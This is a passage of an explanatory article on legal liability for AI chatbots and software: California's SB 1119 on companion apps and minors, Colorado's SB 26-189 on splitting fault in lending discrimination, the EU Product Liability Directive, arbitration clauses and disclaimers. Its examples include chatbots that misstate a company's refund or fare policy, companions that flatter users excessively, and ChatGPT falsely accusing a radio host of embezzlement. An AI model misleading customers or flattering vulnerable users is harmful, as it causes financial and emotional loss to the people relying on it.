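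SB 1119 gives children and their parents a separate right to sue, but no minimum payment. According to the text CalMatters reproduces, a financial loss must exceed $1,000 and emotional harm must amount to serious emotional distress. Under this law, a family can sue over failures such as a missing crisis protocol or a lack of reasonable measures against excessive flattery, but not merely because the company skipped its risk assessment or audit. The legislature dropped an earlier draft's express right to punitive damages.

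SB 1119 may leave a gap in protection for minors. It deletes SB 243's special protections for users known to be minors, apparently from January 1, 2027, but most of the new protections don't start until July 1. A child harmed in between could still rely on SB 243's general rules and on ordinary negligence and product liability law.

Public prosecutors can ask for much larger sums under SB 1119, up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation. If 10,000 children used a companion that negligently lacked a crisis protocol, the maximum would be $50 million, even if no family could prove a loss. But the money goes to public funds rather than to the children.

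### How Colorado divides the blame

Only the attorney general can enforce Colorado's SB 26-189, and ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* puts the penalty at up to $20,000 per violation. Loan applicants can still sue for discrimination under older laws.

In those discrimination suits, SB 26-189 divides fault between the software's developer and its deployer according to how much each contributed. Suppose Omar, the loan applicant, proves unlawful discrimination and a court sets his damages at $50,000. If the lender was 70% at fault and the developer 30%, the lender owes $35,000 and the developer $15,000. If the developer is bankrupt, Omar may not recover the $15,000, because the act does not make either company pay the other's share unless existing law already does.

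The developer shares the fault only if the lender used the software in a way the developer intended, documented, marketed, configured or contracted for. If a lender rejected borrowers using a tool made for sorting customer emails, the developer would owe nothing under this provision. Cozen O'Connor's *Colorado Replaces Its AI Act with a Narrower Transparency-Focused Law* therefore advises developers to state the intended uses clearly. The advice is sensible, but it also gives developers a reason to list as few uses as possible.

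An indemnity is a promise by one company to cover another's legal costs or damages. According to the text from the Colorado General Assembly, an indemnity in a contract between a developer and a deployer cannot make one pay for the other's own part in unlawful discrimination. Without this rule, a large provider could make every small lender cover the provider's mistakes. The rule does not apply to a developer that met its documentation duties and whose customer used the software in an unintended way. Both companies can still buy insurance.

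These rules do not apply to Denise's refund or to a companion's effect on a lonely user. In these cases, the contract between the deployer and the provider largely determines who bears the final cost. Alder & Finch would pay Denise first and could recover the money only if its contract with the provider allowed it.

The European Union is about to make it easier to recover damages from either company. Its new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product and is due to cover products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. An injured person can claim the full amount from any company liable for the same damage, including the maker of a defective component. The directive covers medically recognized psychological harm, which could matter for AI companions, but not purely financial losses such as a refused refund.

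Even a clear right to compensation is worth little if the company has no money. Character.AI is in bankruptcy, and the buyer of a bankrupt company's assets usually does not take on its old debts. A user the app harmed last year may therefore have to share what is left with other creditors.

### Arbitration clauses and disclaimers

An arbitration clause sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. American law generally enforces such clauses against consumers, along with terms that ban class actions. The ban on class actions often matters more for small losses. If Robin wrongly refused 500 customers $180 each, their combined loss of $90,000 would be enough to interest a lawyer, but hardly anyone would hire one over $180. Many clauses still allow claims in small claims court, so Denise could file one there on her own.

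Arbitration clauses do not bind attorneys general, who never agreed to them, and minors can often cancel contracts they accepted. A company that is not a party to the contract may also be unable to enforce its terms. In an antitrust suit by ChatGPT users, Microsoft failed to force the claims into arbitration, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*, although the judge then dismissed the antitrust claim.

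Disclaimers protect companies better for some personas than for others. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in a defamation suit by Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely accused of embezzlement. The judge relied partly on OpenAI's warnings that ChatGPT can make mistakes, and the journalist who received the answer had not believed it. Moffatt, by contrast, had good reason to believe an airline's chatbot about the airline's own fares. A note under Robin's replies that "AI can make mistakes" would be a weak defence if a customer had asked about the shop's own returns policy, because a shop ought to know its policy.

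### Whether liability leads companies to test

Negligence law gives a deployer reason to test because testing prevents some errors and a record of it helps to show reasonable care. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, so it had little to support its defence. Under strict product liability, a record of careful testing may not excuse a defect, but testing still reduces liability if it prevents injuries. A warning is also less likely to excuse a design that the company could reasonably have made safer.

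Deception law has a weaker effect, because a company can reduce its risk by no longer advertising its companion as safe, without changing the companion. Colorado's new act also favors notices over tests, so a lender's main reason to test for bias is the risk that someone will find evidence of discrimination and sue.

Few people go to court over small losses. Suppose that testing Robin would cost $5,000 and prevent those 500 wrong refusals. If only five customers went to small claims court and won, Alder & Finch would pay them a total of $900 plus fees, so not testing would be cheaper. If there were also a 10% chance that an attorney general would make it repay everyone, the expected cost of not testing would rise by about $9,000, before any penalty, and would exceed the cost of the test.
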